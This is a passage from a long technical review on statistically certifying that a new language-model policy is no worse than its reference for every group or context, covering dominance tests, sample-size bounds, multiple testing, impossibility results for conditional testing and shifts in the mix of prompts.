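| Reference policy | RAD, Melnyk and colleagues | DPO, for margins between two responses |

As of December 2026, no published study appears to train the same model under both pooled and per-prompt dominance and compare the results. Melnyk and colleagues come closest. They compare their method with DPO and report larger gaps between preferred and rejected responses at every quantile. But the quantiles are pooled over prompts, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether either method did worse on particular prompts.

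An objective for such a study is easy to write down. It would combine RAD's comparison of quantiles with RePO's order of operations, and penalise

E_x [ ∫ max(Q_new(p|x) − Q_ref(p|x), 0) dp ],

where Q(p|x) is a quantile of the costs on prompt x alone. This is zero exactly when the new policy has per-prompt dominance over the reference in cost. The obstacle is estimation: with the two responses per prompt that RAD and HC-RLHF draw, even an exact copy of the reference would seem to lose on many prompts by chance.

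## The evidence needed to show that no group is worse off

Chance can make a policy look worse than its reference in a whole group, just as it can on a single prompt, but an evaluator can usually collect more responses from a group. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a new policy dominates the reference in every group on a finite list, such as 100 languages. The amount of data needed depends on what the evaluator assumes before seeing any.

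### Presuming dominance or nondominance

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that the evaluator rejects only if the data would be very unlikely if the claim were true. At the 5 percent level, a test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time. The *power* of a test is its chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis.

Most tests of dominance take dominance as the null hypothesis, as Davidson and Duclos explain. Rejecting it shows that the new policy does worse at some threshold, but failing to reject it may only mean that the sample was small. In the running example, the minority's chance of a useless answer rises from 0.30 to 0.50. With 100 minority responses from each policy, a test at the 5 percent level detects the rise about 90 percent of the time. With 20 from each, it misses the rise more than half the time. If an evaluator approved every policy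 that showed no significant loss, testing less would make approval easier. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2016) notes that people sometimes treat a failure to reject as a guarantee of dominance, and calls this "simply wrong".

If nondominance is the null hypothesis, the burden of proof is on the new policy, and rejecting the null leaves dominance as the only possibility. Davidson and Duclos illustrate the difference between this null and a null of dominance using outcomes with three possible values, like the rewards in the running example. Both CDFs equal 1 at the highest value, so only the gaps at the two lower values matter. An evaluator can reject dominance if either gap is clearly negative, but can reject nondominance only if both are clearly positive. The table gives the true gaps for the running example and for policy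 B, the medical assistant that turned some acceptable answers into excellent ones.

| | F_ref − F_new at 0 | F_ref − F_new at 1 | What enough data can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.10 | 0.10 | Dominance |
| Minority | −0.20 | −0.10 | Nondominance |
| Policy B | 0 | 0.20 | Neither |

Policy B dominates its reference, but this method cannot reliably show it, however large the sample. Both policies are equally likely to give a harmful answer, so a test at the 5 percent level finds policy B better at that threshold only about 5 percent of the time. Any policy that leaves one group unchanged has the same problem.

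Companies that run online experiments allow a margin when they test for harm. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) reports that the music service Spotify releases a change only if at least one success metric improves and the data rule out a loss larger than a fixed margin on every *guardrail metric*. For dominance with a margin of 0.05, the evaluator must show that F_new(t) exceeds F_ref(t) by less than 0.05. If the new policy leaves a group's return probabilities at the reference's 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, this takes about 1,440 responses per policy for 90 percent power at one threshold. A real loss of up to 5 percentage points can still pass.

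### Restricted dominance

Reward models usually give continuous scores, and the CDFs of two continuous distributions always tie at the ends of the range, where both are 0 below the lowest possible return and 1 at the highest. Davidson and Duclos show that these ties make it impossible to reject nondominance over the whole range. Suppose that each policy gives N responses and the new policy dominates in the sample. The lowest return then comes from the reference, so at that return the reference's estimated CDF is 1/N and the new policy's is 0. The t statistic, which divides this gap by its estimated standard error, is √(N/(N − 1)). The test needs about 1.645 at every threshold, but this statistic is 1.005 for N = 100 and even closer to 1 for larger samples. More data don't help because the lowest return is still a single observation.

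Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues describe an even stronger result. No valid test of nondominance at the 5 percent level has more power than ignoring the data and rejecting nondominance at random 5 percent of the time, because a change in the far tail, too rare to appear in the sample, can create or destroy dominance. Berger proved this in 1988 for comparing one sample with a known distribution, and the result extends to two samples.

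Davidson and Duclos therefore test *restricted dominance*, which requires F_new(t) ≤ F_ref(t) only for thresholds between two limits. If it holds, the new policy has at least as high an expected utility as the reference for every non-decreasing utility function that is constant below the lower limit and constant above the upper one. Such a function treats everyone below a survival income as equally deprived in a study of poverty, and all returns below the lower limit as equally bad for an assistant. The new policy is no more likely than the reference to fall below that limit, but its responses there may be much worse. Discrete rewards don't need this restriction if the lowest value is common enough, as it is in the running example.

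Even large samples may show dominance over only part of the income range. Davidson and Duclos compared annual household incomes, adjusted for household size, using 49,600 US and 25,000 UK observations. At the 5 percent level, they could show that the UK distribution dominated the US one between $1,550 and $5,680. At the 10 percent level, the range was $1,068 to $5,784. They distinguish limits like these, which come from the data and move outward as samples grow, from limits that someone sets in advance on ethical grounds.

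Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues relax dominance differently, by measuring the share of ranks at which the new policy does worse. This share is 10 percent for policy A in the medical example. We can show from data that the share is small without choosing a range of returns. A higher mean does not guarantee a small share. For example, a normal distribution with mean 0.337 and standard deviation 1.5 has a higher mean than the standard normal distribution, but is worse at 25 percent of ranks.

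Most of these tests also assume that the evaluator looks at the data once, at a planned sample size. Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Betting on Bets*, found that three standard tests exceeded their 5 percent false-alarm rate when they checked the results continuously. In their alternative, an imagined sceptic bets against the new policy's dominance, staking part of a fund on each pair of returns, one from each policy. The sceptic wins if only the new policy's return is at or below a threshold, and loses if only the reference's is. If dominance holds, the bets do not favour the sceptic, so the fund has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time and reject dominance if the fund has reached that level.

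To show dominance when returns have finitely many values, the evaluator reverses the bets, keeps a separate fund for each threshold, and waits until the smallest fund reaches 20 times its starting value. Arnold and colleagues' guarantee that this eventually happens applies only if the new policy is ahead by some minimum gap at every threshold tested.

### How many responses each group needs

The *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* (DKW) limits the error of an estimated CDF at all thresholds at once. Let F̂(t) be the share of k independent returns that are t or less. In a form equivalent to the one in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025), the inequality is

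P(the largest gap between F̂ and F exceeds Δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2kΔ²).

Massart proved this version. Wei and Dudley (2011) note in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case* that the leading constant of 2 cannot be smaller for continuous distributions. Setting the right side equal to an acceptable error probability δ gives k = ln(2/δ)/(2Δ²).

To estimate both policies' CDFs within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, an evaluator can allow each estimate an error probability of 0.025. This requires ln(80)/0.005, or 877, responses per policy. With 100 groups there are 200 CDFs, so the error probability for each falls to 0.00025, and the evaluator needs ln(8,000)/0.005, or 1,798, responses per policy in each group. The requirement per group only about doubles because it grows with the logarithm of the number of groups.

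Finding enough prompts from small groups is harder. If a group makes up 0.1 percent of traffic, collecting 1,798 of its prompts takes about 1.8 million random draws. The 1,798 must be separate prompts, because ten responses to one prompt are not ten independent draws from the group.

If each CDF may be off by 0.05, the gap between them may be off by 0.10. The majority's true gain in the running example is 0.10 at both thresholds, so 877 responses per policy would not reliably establish it. Cutting the error of each CDF to 0.025 takes four times as many responses, or 3,506 per policy, for one comparison. With 100 groups, it takes 7,190 per policy in each group. Even a policy identical to its reference shows some gap by chance. Wei and Dudley's two-sample version implies that, with 577 responses from each, this gap would exceed 0.08 at some threshold less than 5 percent of the time.

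Tests built specifically for dominance can need far less data than tests based on confidence bands around each CDF. In one simulation by Arnold and colleagues, their method rejected a false claim of dominance after an average of 110 observations, while they expected the band-based tests to need between 390 and 3,800.

### When every group has to pass

An evaluator who wants to show dominance for the whole list can test every threshold in every group at the 5 percent level and approve the policy only if it passes every test. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*, and it needs no correction for the number of tests. Suppose the new policy is worse at some threshold in Finnish. It passes that test at most 5 percent of the time, so it is approved at most 5 percent of the time. Testing more languages cannot raise this probability, because the policy must pass those tests too. Schultzberg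 and colleagues prove the result for any set of tests that must all pass.

A policy that is better in every group can still fail a rule that requires it to pass a test in each one. With 100 groups and independent tests that each have 90 percent power, the chance that it passes them all is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. For a 90 percent chance overall, each test needs about 99.9 percent power. In a normal approximation, the required sample is proportional to (1.645 + z)², where z is 1.28 for 90 percent power and 3.07 for 99.9 percent, so each group needs about 2.6 times as much data. Schultzberg and colleagues get nearly the same power requirement by dividing the acceptable chance of a wrong failure, here 10 percent, by the number of tests. Their rule also works when the tests are not independent.

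If every group gained as much as the majority does in the running example, about 1,100 responses per policy in each group would be enough for all 200 tests, covering two thresholds in each group, to pass at least 90 percent of the time. The DKW bands require 7,190 for the same gap, but they also estimate each group's gain or loss with a known error. The combined test gives only one pass-or-fail result for the whole list, and a failure doesn't show that any group is worse off.

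### Searching for a group that loses

If the evaluator assumes dominance in every group and tests for exceptions, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of groups. If the new policy behaves exactly like the reference in all 100 groups, and each independent test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) uses the same formula to get about 34 percent for eight metrics.

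The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 100 groups is tested at a level of 0.0005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent but makes real losses harder to detect. With 100 responses per policy, the chance of detecting the minority's loss falls from about 90 to about 37 percent, and bringing it back to 90 percent takes about 240 responses per policy. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. Schultzberg recommends it across all metrics when any one of them can stop an experiment. If an alarm only leads the evaluator to collect more data on that group, a few false alarms do little harm.

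Bonferroni is especially conservative when a policy helps most groups. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (Zhao, Small and Su, 2017) gives an example with 100 p-values. A *p-value* is the chance of seeing evidence at least as strong as that observed if the null hypothesis is true. Two of the p-values are 0.001 and the other 98 are close to 1. Bonferroni multiplies the smallest by 100, which gives 0.1, so neither of the two apparent exceptions is significant. The paper instead drops every p-value above 0.5 and divides the rest by 0.5 to account for the selection. The smallest is then 0.002, and multiplying it by the number of remaining tests, two, gives 0.004. The method needs independent tests and p-values that stay valid after the selection, as those from many standard one-sided tests do.

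### Effects that change sign

In medical statistics, a treatment has a *qualitative* or *crossover interaction* when it helps some groups and harms others. To test for this, Gail and Simon (1985) divide each group's estimated effect by its standard error, square the result, and add up the squares separately for groups that gained and groups that lost. They conclude that there is a crossover if the smaller sum exceeds a critical value, which is 2.71 for two groups at the 5 percent level.

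Suppose both policies answered the same 1,000 prompts and the results matched the running example exactly. For mean returns, the majority's square would be 31.0 and the minority's 7.4, so the test would detect a crossover. With 200 prompts, 20 of them from the minority, the minority's square would be 1.5 and the test would not detect the crossover. Because the null hypothesis is that no crossover exists, failing to reject it would not show that the minority is no worse off.

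*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes both Gail and Simon's test and the *range test* as biased and not very powerful. Piantadosi and Gail (1993) introduced the range test, which uses only the largest and smallest standardised effects, as an alternative to Gail and Simon's test in *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions*. Showing that an effect changes direction between groups is harder than showing that it differs in size. *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions* reports a nominally significant difference between the effects in US and other patients in LEADER, a large trial of a diabetes drug (p = 0.049), but Gail and Simon's test gave no evidence of a crossover (p = 0.40).

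Many small groups make the problem worse. Dukes, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Tests of Treatment Effect Homogeneity for Policy-Makers*, warn of a "potentially disastrous power loss" from estimating each group's effect separately. They instead search a class of rules that assign treatment according to patients' characteristics. If some rule gives better results than both treating everybody and treating nobody, the effect must change sign somewhere. A badly chosen class of rules lowers the test's power but does not produce extra false alarms in large samples.

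Guidance on clinical trials is cautious about claims for subgroups. *Introduction to Trial-Level Subgroup Analysis* warns that significance within each subgroup does not show whether the effects differ. In its hypothetical trial of a blood-pressure drug, a direct comparison of the effects in patients under 50 and in older patients gives p = 0.89. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives more weight to a subgroup's own result when the difference between subgroups is significant, especially if the researchers planned only a few such analyses, and otherwise suggests relying on the overall result. This advice stops doctors from acting on noise. But when a group is too small for the test to have much power, relying on the overall result means assuming that the group shares the overall gain, and a developer who promises that no group will be worse off cannot assume this.

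### Getting more from limited data

Evaluators can avoid some false findings by choosing the groups before seeing the results. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) explains that using the same data to find groups and to test them overstates the evidence, and that small groups are easy to discover by chance. Suppose the new policy is identical to the reference in 100 groups, 30 percent of answers in each group are useless, and the evaluator has 100 responses per policy per group. In the worst-looking group, the share of useless answers would typically seem to rise by about 16 percentage points, nearly as much as the minority's real loss of 20. To explore, an evaluator can look for suspicious groups in one set of prompts and test them on a fresh set.

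Oversampling small groups saves the most data. Drawing 1,798 prompts from each of the 100 groups takes 179,800 prompts, a tenth of the number that random sampling needs if the smallest group makes up 0.1 percent of traffic. The evaluator must then weight each group by its share of traffic when computing pooled results. If half of the prompts in the running example came from the minority, the unweighted share of useless answers under the new policy would be 35 percent instead of 23 percent, and the policy would wrongly seem to fail pooled dominance.

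Evaluators can also use *partial pooling*, which combines each group's estimate with the overall one. Bi and colleagues note that it pulls groups with little data more strongly toward the overall result. This usually makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide a loss in an unusual group. Suppose the evaluator assumes that changes in the rate of useless answers vary across groups around the overall fall of 7 points, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the minority's observed rise is 20 points, partial pooling reduces the estimated rise to about 2.5 points with 100 responses per policy, and turns it into a fall of about 5.6 points with 10.

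Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Powerful randomization tests for subgroup analysis*, share information across groups without pulling their results toward one another. They use some of the data from every group to model how the effect varies with people's characteristics, then test each group on the remaining data, using the model to remove some of the noise. In simulations, this gave more power than testing without such a model. The tests stay valid even if the model is wrong, because fitting it never uses the treatment assignments that the tests rely on. But their null hypothesis is that the treatment changes nothing for anyone in the group, so rejecting it shows that the treatment affected at least one person but does not rule out harm.

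## Why dominance in every context cannot be certified from samples alone

The methods of the previous section need a finite list of groups, with responses to many different prompts in each. These conditions rarely hold when dominance is required in every context. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, and most long prompts that people write occur only once. An evaluator who wants to certify dominance on every prompt must therefore draw conclusions about prompts that nobody has tried.

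### Contexts that the sample misses

Suppose an evaluator draws n contexts at random, collects as many responses as they like from both policies in each, and then decides whether to certify that the policy dominates its reference in every context. They want to certify wrongly at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the two policies are like.

Suppose the new policy dominates in every context. Now change its returns so that it always earns the lowest possible return in a set of contexts with total probability η. If the reference sometimes earns more in those contexts, per-context dominance fails.

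The evaluator can notice the change only if the sample includes a spoiled context. All n draws miss the spoiled set with probability (1 − η)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nη. When they miss it, the data look exactly as they would have in the original case. So

P(certify in the original case) ≤ P(certify in the spoiled case) + nη ≤ 0.05 + nη.

With 10,000 contexts and η equal to one in ten million, the right side is 0.051. If contexts vary continuously, η can be arbitrarily small, so the evaluator certifies a truly dominant policy at most 5 percent of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and certifying at random 5 percent of the time.

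Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues' result about the far tail uses a similar idea, with the change hidden among rare returns instead of rare contexts. Discrete rewards avoid the problem in the tail but not this one, because the sample misses the contexts themselves. A finite list of contexts doesn't help much either if it is long. If 100,000 of 10 million equally likely prompts are tested, the chance of including one particular spoiled prompt is at most 1 percent. A test that wrongly certifies at most 5 percent of the time therefore has at most a 6 percent chance of certifying a policy that does dominate for every prompt.

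### Looking for a failure with one response per context

An evaluator can instead presume dominance and look for evidence against it. Even this can be impossible with usage logs, where each context typically occurs once and only one policy responds to it.

Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, study tests of whether two populations have the same distribution of outcomes in every context. For policies, the data would be a fixed number of context-return pairs from each policy, with contexts and returns both varying continuously. Suppose a test reports a difference at most 5 percent of the time whenever the two policies have the same return distribution in every context. Lee and colleagues prove that it then also reports a difference at most 5 percent of the time when the distributions differ in some or all contexts, however large the samples and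 however different the policies.

The same limit applies to tests whose null hypothesis is per-context dominance. Equal return distributions in every context are a special case of dominance, so a valid test of dominance is also a valid test of equality, and the theorem applies to it. Such a test therefore rejects dominance at most 5 percent of the time whenever the distributions differ, even if the new policy does worse.

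In an example from *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025), two quantities each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of a number C, plus separate random noise. They look strongly related and C looks irrelevant, although C accounts for the whole relationship. Similarly, a new policy may have much lower returns in the logs only because returns depend on the thirtieth decimal of the context and the new policy received the unfavourable digits. The two policies would then be equally good at each exact value of the context, but no value occurs twice, so the evaluator can't compare them there directly. A test that has to allow for every such pattern, in any decimal place, can't treat any observed gap as evidence.

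Lee and colleagues build on *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019). Two policies have the same return distribution in every context exactly when the return is independent of the policy's identity, given the context. Shah and Peters prove that no valid test of such conditional independence has power against any alternative if the context is continuous. Their proof assumes that each observation's policy is random, but a comparison of two samples fixes the number of observations from each. Lee and colleagues extend the result to that case. Shah and Peters note that the result also holds for discrete returns, but that the context has to be continuous. If the context takes only two values, an evaluator can test each separately and combine the results.

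The difficulty remains even when the differences are not small. Shah and Peters show that some dependent distributions are well separated from every conditionally independent one: in each comparison, the two distributions' probabilities for some event differ by at least 1/24, or by an amount arbitrarily close to it. A mixture of many hidden patterns can still closely imitate such a distribution, although no single hidden pattern can.

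If an evaluator assigns each incoming prompt to a policy by a coin toss, both policies face the same mix of digits, so the hidden-digit explanation fails. Shah and Peters mention that conditional independence becomes testable when one of the two conditional distributions is known, and here the evaluator knows that each policy has a chance of one half in every context. By the averaging argument, a loss in the pooled results is then evidence against per-context dominance. Random assignment therefore makes some failures of dominance detectable, but it does not make dominance certifiable, because the argument about spoiled contexts already assumes that both policies respond in the same contexts.

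### Several responses to the same prompt

An evaluator of language models can send the same prompt more than once, whereas a labour economist sees only one career per person. In the earlier pair of policies with identical pooled returns, suppose the reference is the one with an even chance of success on every prompt, while the new policy always fails on half of the prompts and always succeeds on the rest. With only one response per prompt from each policy, an evaluator who cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart has no way to distinguish the policies.

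Two responses per prompt are enough to show that the new policy is worse than the reference on some prompts. The reference's two scores agree on about half of the prompts, while the new policy's always agree. If the new policy were at least as good on every prompt, its failure rate would never exceed the reference's rate of one half. Since its average failure rate is also one half, its rate would have to be exactly one half on every prompt, and its two scores would agree only half of the time. The evaluator may not yet know which prompts these are. Ten responses per prompt are enough to identify them, because the new policy fails all ten times on each, which the reference would do with probability 1/1,024.

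Sampling more responses to the same prompts provides no information about prompts outside the sample. At best, the evaluator can put an upper limit on how common failures are. If the new policy did worse on 0.3 percent of prompts, 1,000 random prompts would include none of these with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. An evaluator who finds no failures on 1,000 prompts can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that failures affect less than 0.3 percent of traffic. In a service that receives a million prompts a day, this still allows nearly 3,000 failing prompts.

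Even this conclusion assumes that the evaluator recognises every failure in the sample. Estimating both policies' CDFs to within 0.05 on all 1,000 prompts, with 95 percent confidence, takes 2,258 responses per policy per prompt by the DKW inequality, or about 4.5 million in total. The comparison could still miss losses of up to 10 percentage points.

### Regression, reweighting and random assignment

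Lee and colleagues conclude that testing needs further assumptions. Shah and Peters' method, the *generalised covariance measure*, assumes that regression can predict both the return and the policy's identity from the context. It checks whether the two regressions' prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid only if the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n as the sample size n grows.

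He and colleagues point out that this measure averages the dependence over contexts, so it can miss masking. In the running example, the new policy raises the majority's mean return by 0.2 and lowers the minority's by 0.3. If the minority sent 40 percent of prompts and a coin toss assigned the policies, the average would be 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0, and the test would have no power to detect either change. Weighted versions can avoid the cancellation if the evaluator chooses suitable weights for the contexts.

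Lee and colleagues offer two general approaches. One converts any test of conditional independence into a comparison of two samples, under the same assumptions. The other estimates how much more often each context occurs in one sample than in the other, then reweights one sample to match. The second approach depends on estimating that ratio accurately, so it would fail if the ratio depended on the thirtieth decimal of the context.

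When the two policies face the same mix of contexts, much weaker assumptions are enough to look for failures. *Conditional Stochastic Dominance Testing* (Delgado and Escanciano, 2013) uses a running total. Suppose the context is a user's age. For each threshold t, the evaluator adds up, from the youngest users to the oldest, how much more often the new policy's returns fall at or below t than the reference's do. If the new policy dominates at every age, this total never rises, so a rise between two ages is evidence of a loss for users in that range. The test measures how far the estimated totals depart from this pattern and gets its critical value by simulation. It doesn't need to estimate the return distribution at any single age. In large samples, the test has the correct false-alarm rate and detects any fixed failure, but with a small sample it can still miss a narrow one.

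Delgado and Escanciano applied the method to the National Supported Work Demonstration, a 1970s US programme that gave temporary jobs to disadvantaged workers chosen at random. The data cover 297 men in the programme and 425 in the control group, and the outcome is the change in yearly earnings from 1975 to 1978. Earlier work had found a positive average effect. Delgado and Escanciano rejected the hypothesis that the mean effect was non-negative at every age (p = 0.028). They could no longer reject it after leaving out men under 21 (p = 0.203), which suggests that the programme did not help the youngest participants.

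Delgado and Escanciano could not reject dominance of the whole earnings distribution at every age (p = 0.537). But dominance implies a mean at least as high, so if the mean effect was negative at some ages, dominance failed there too. The broader test evidently had less power here. They compare it to a joint test of several parameters, which may not be significant even when a test of one of them is.

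Chang, Lee and Whang (2015), in *Nonparametric tests of conditional treatment effects*, estimate the effects in each context by averaging over nearby observations. Their tests also take dominance as the null hypothesis, and have the correct false-alarm rate in large samples. They can detect some failures of dominance that shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so with four times the data they can detect some failures half as large. The paper applies the tests to Korean data on single-sex schooling and academic achievement.

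In the test for any difference at all, the smallest detectable difference grows by a factor of h^(−d/4), where h is the width of the averaging window and d is the number of continuous characteristics. With h = 0.1, this factor is about 1.8 for one characteristic and 316 for ten. Numerical representations of prompts typically have hundreds of dimensions.

### Continuity at chosen contexts

Bugni, Canay and Kim (2026), in *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance at Target Points*, test for dominance only in a few contexts that the evaluator chooses in advance. They apply the test to household spending at the retirement age and to student achievement in small classes at the median level of teacher experience.

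1. Choose a target context z₀.
2. From each sample, keep the outcomes of the observations whose contexts are closest to z₀.
3. Find the largest amount by which one group's estimated CDF exceeds the other's, in the direction that would contradict dominance.
4. Reject dominance at z₀ if this amount exceeds a critical value that depends only on the number of observations kept.

Bugni and colleagues assume that the two return distributions change continuously near z₀, so close neighbours behave almost like draws from z₀ itself. They need no further smoothness, and returns may be discrete. Their critical value can be conservative for discrete returns, and they provide a less conservative one for returns with few possible values.

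With 20 neighbours from each policy and the standard critical value, the test rejects dominance only if the new policy's estimated CDF is at least 0.40 higher than the reference's at some threshold. In the running example, the new policy gives the minority 50 percent useless answers instead of 30. In a context with a failure of that size, the test rejects dominance less than a fifth of the time. Keeping more neighbours increases power but brings in contexts less like z₀. For prompts, the evaluator also has to define closeness. Two questions about a drug dose may differ by one word, such as "child", and need opposite answers.

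Continuity alone cannot extend a conclusion from tested contexts to every context, because it does not limit how quickly a return distribution changes between them. A known limit on that rate would be enough. Suppose the context is a difficulty score x between 0 and 1, and each policy's return CDF, F(t|x), changes by at most 0.5 per unit of x, so the gap between the two CDFs changes by at most 1 per unit. The evaluator tests ten evenly spaced scores (0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95), with many responses at each. If the new policy's CDF is lower than the reference's by more than 0.05 at all ten scores and every threshold below the top return, it is lower at those thresholds for every score, because no score is more than 0.05 from a tested one and the gap can shrink by at most 0.05 over that distance.

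This certifies dominance in every context, but only if the limit of 0.5 holds. The data can't confirm that limit, since a spoiled set of contexts would violate it only where there are no samples. The number of combinations to check also rises steeply with the number of characteristics. With ten possible scores for each, ten characteristics give 10 billion combinations.

### Fitting a model over a whole range

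Yang, Zhuang and Song (2026), in *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance via Copula Derivatives*, reach a conclusion about a continuous range of contexts by assuming more. A *copula* describes how two quantities depend on each other in terms of their ranks, separately from how each is distributed. If C is the copula of the context X and the outcome Y, then

P(Y ≤ y | X = x) = ∂C(u, v)/∂u, at u = F_X(x) and v = F_Y(y).

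Yang and colleagues estimate F_X and F_Y directly from each group's data. They estimate the copula C by fitting 13 standard families and averaging them, with more weight on those that fit better. They assume that the true copula belongs to one of these families and that this family fits strictly better than the rest. Every observation then helps to estimate the distribution in every context. A standard family has only one or two parameters, so it can hardly represent a narrow set of bad contexts among good ones. The assumption avoids the impossibility results by ruling out such failures.

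In their application, Yang and colleagues compare the adult incomes of people whose parents had different levels of education but similar incomes. The data cover 1,047 people from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US survey. The context is the parents' income rank when the child was 13 to 17, and the outcome is the child's own family-income rank at ages 30 to 36. They test dominance in both directions for each pair of groups, and count one group as dominating only if the test does not reject that ordering and does reject the opposite one. The p-values below include a correction for the six tests.

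| Parents' years of schooling | p if the higher group dominates | p if the lower group dominates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more, against 13–15 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Inconclusive |
| 13–15, against 12 or fewer | 1.000 | 0.205 | Inconclusive |
| 16 or more, against 12 or fewer | 1.000 | 0.006 | Higher group dominates |

Only the comparison of the highest and lowest groups was conclusive. At every combination of parental and adult income rank that Yang and colleagues checked, people with highly educated parents were an estimated 3 to 20 percentage points less likely to end up at or below that adult rank than people in the lowest group. The comparison leaves out the lowest and highest 3 percent of each group's parental and adult ranks. The result also depends on the choice of data, since the corrected p-value rose to 0.078 when they used only one of the survey's component samples and to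 0.144 when they replaced family income with individual earnings. They present the result as a description, not as an effect of education.

The method finds the right family of copulas more reliably with larger samples. In one simulation with the true family among the candidates, it did so for both groups in 42 percent of runs with 200 people per group and in 70 percent with 500. The false alarm rate still stayed close to 5 percent with the faster of the two methods for setting critical values, and also in a design where the true copula was generally not among the candidates.

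The two-way rule gives weaker protection than a test whose null hypothesis is nondominance. If the opposite ordering is true, the rule wrongly declares dominance at most about 5 percent of the time in large samples, but it can also err when neither group dominates. In the running example, a large gain for the majority would soon lead the test to reject the claim that the reference dominates everywhere. With few minority responses, the test might also fail to reject the claim that the new policy dominates everywhere, and the rule would then declare dominance despite the minority's loss. Yang and colleagues show that this error disappears as samples grow if the assumption about the copula holds. That assumption may be a reasonable approximation for childhood income, which is a single number. Free-text prompts have no comparable scale along which a developer could expect returns to follow a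 standard family.

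## What happens when the mix of contexts changes

A pooled result holds for the mix of contexts it was measured on. That mix rarely stays the same, so a policy that dominates its reference this year may not do so next year. The mix can change when a company opens its assistant to a new country or when a price rise drives away casual users. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example, in which each combination of diagnostic tests appears in the data only as often as doctors happened to order it.

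### Dominance under every mix

Suppose a new mix gives each context x the probability w(x)P(x), where the weights w(x) are nonnegative and average 1 under the old mix. A weight of 2 makes a context twice as common, and a weight of 0 removes it. Suppose also that both policies face the new mix and that their return distributions within each context stay the same. Let D(t|x) = F_new(t|x) − F_ref(t|x), so that a positive D is a loss at threshold t. The new policy then dominates under the new mix when

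Σ w(x) P(x) D(t|x) ≤ 0 for every t.

A policy dominates its reference under every mix of contexts if and only if it dominates in each context. The "if" direction follows from the averaging argument, which holds for any weights.

For the converse, suppose per-context dominance fails. Then there is a threshold t* and a set B of contexts with positive probability such that D(t*|x) is positive for every x in B. (A single threshold is enough because CDFs are right-continuous, so a failure at any threshold implies a failure at a rational one. There are only countably many rational thresholds, and countably many sets of probability zero cannot add up to a positive probability.) Let w(x) be 1/P(B) on B and 0 elsewhere. The sum at t* is then the average of D(t*|x) over B, which is positive, so the policy does not dominate under this mix.

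The same proof works for a fixed list of groups, with one losing group in place of B, so dominance under every mix of the listed groups is the same as group dominance, provided the mix inside each group does not change.

A similar relationship holds in *conformal prediction*, a method that gives a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) explain that a guarantee that holds in every context also holds under any change in the mix of contexts, but is harder to obtain than a guarantee for one known new mix.

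### Break-even shares

In the running example, the reference has F(0) = 0.30 and F(1) = 0.70 under every mix, because it treats both groups alike. The new policy's results depend on the minority's share of prompts.

| Minority's share | F_new(0) | F_new(1) | Mean return | Which policy dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.230 | 0.620 | 1.150 | New policy |
| 25% | 0.275 | 0.650 | 1.075 | New policy |
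| 33.3% | 0.300 | 0.667 | 1.033 | New policy |
| 40% | 0.320 | 0.680 | 1.000 | Neither |
| 50% | 0.350 | 0.700 | 0.950 | Reference |
| 60% | 0.380 | 0.720 | 0.900 | Reference |

If the majority gains a at some threshold and the minority loses b, the two cancel when the minority's share is a/(a + b). This is 0.1/0.3, or one third, for useless answers, and 0.1/0.2, or one half, for scores of at most 1. The policy therefore keeps its pooled dominance until the minority's share exceeds one third. Between one third and one half the CDFs cross, and from one half upwards the reference dominates. The means are equal at 40 percent, so a developer who watched only the mean would notice the problem after dominance had already been lost.

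A break-even share is only as accurate as the estimate of the loss. With 100 minority responses per policy, the 95 percent interval for the minority's 20-point loss runs from about 7 to 33 points. Even if the majority's gain is known exactly, the break-even share for useless answers could be from 23 to 60 percent.

When there are many characteristics, many different shifts could overturn a result, and *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (2021) looks for the smallest. In an experiment with 64 combinations of characteristics, this shift gave more weight to people for whom the estimated effect had the opposite sign. The largest change was in the proportion of smokers. The census does not record smoking, so the paper compares this change with observed shifts in characteristics that the census does record to assess how plausible it is. A developer could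 likewise check whether the minority's share has ever moved by as much as 23 points.

A developer who knows the new mix can reweight existing results instead of demanding dominance under every mix. Suppose each policy has answered 1,000 prompts, 100 of them from the minority, and the minority's share is about to rise to 25 percent. Each minority response gets a weight of 2.5 and each majority response a weight of 0.83. The weighted results are about as precise as those from 800 unweighted responses. For a rise to 50 percent, the precision falls to that of 360 responses, because the 100 minority responses carry half the total weight.

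### Every subpopulation of a given size

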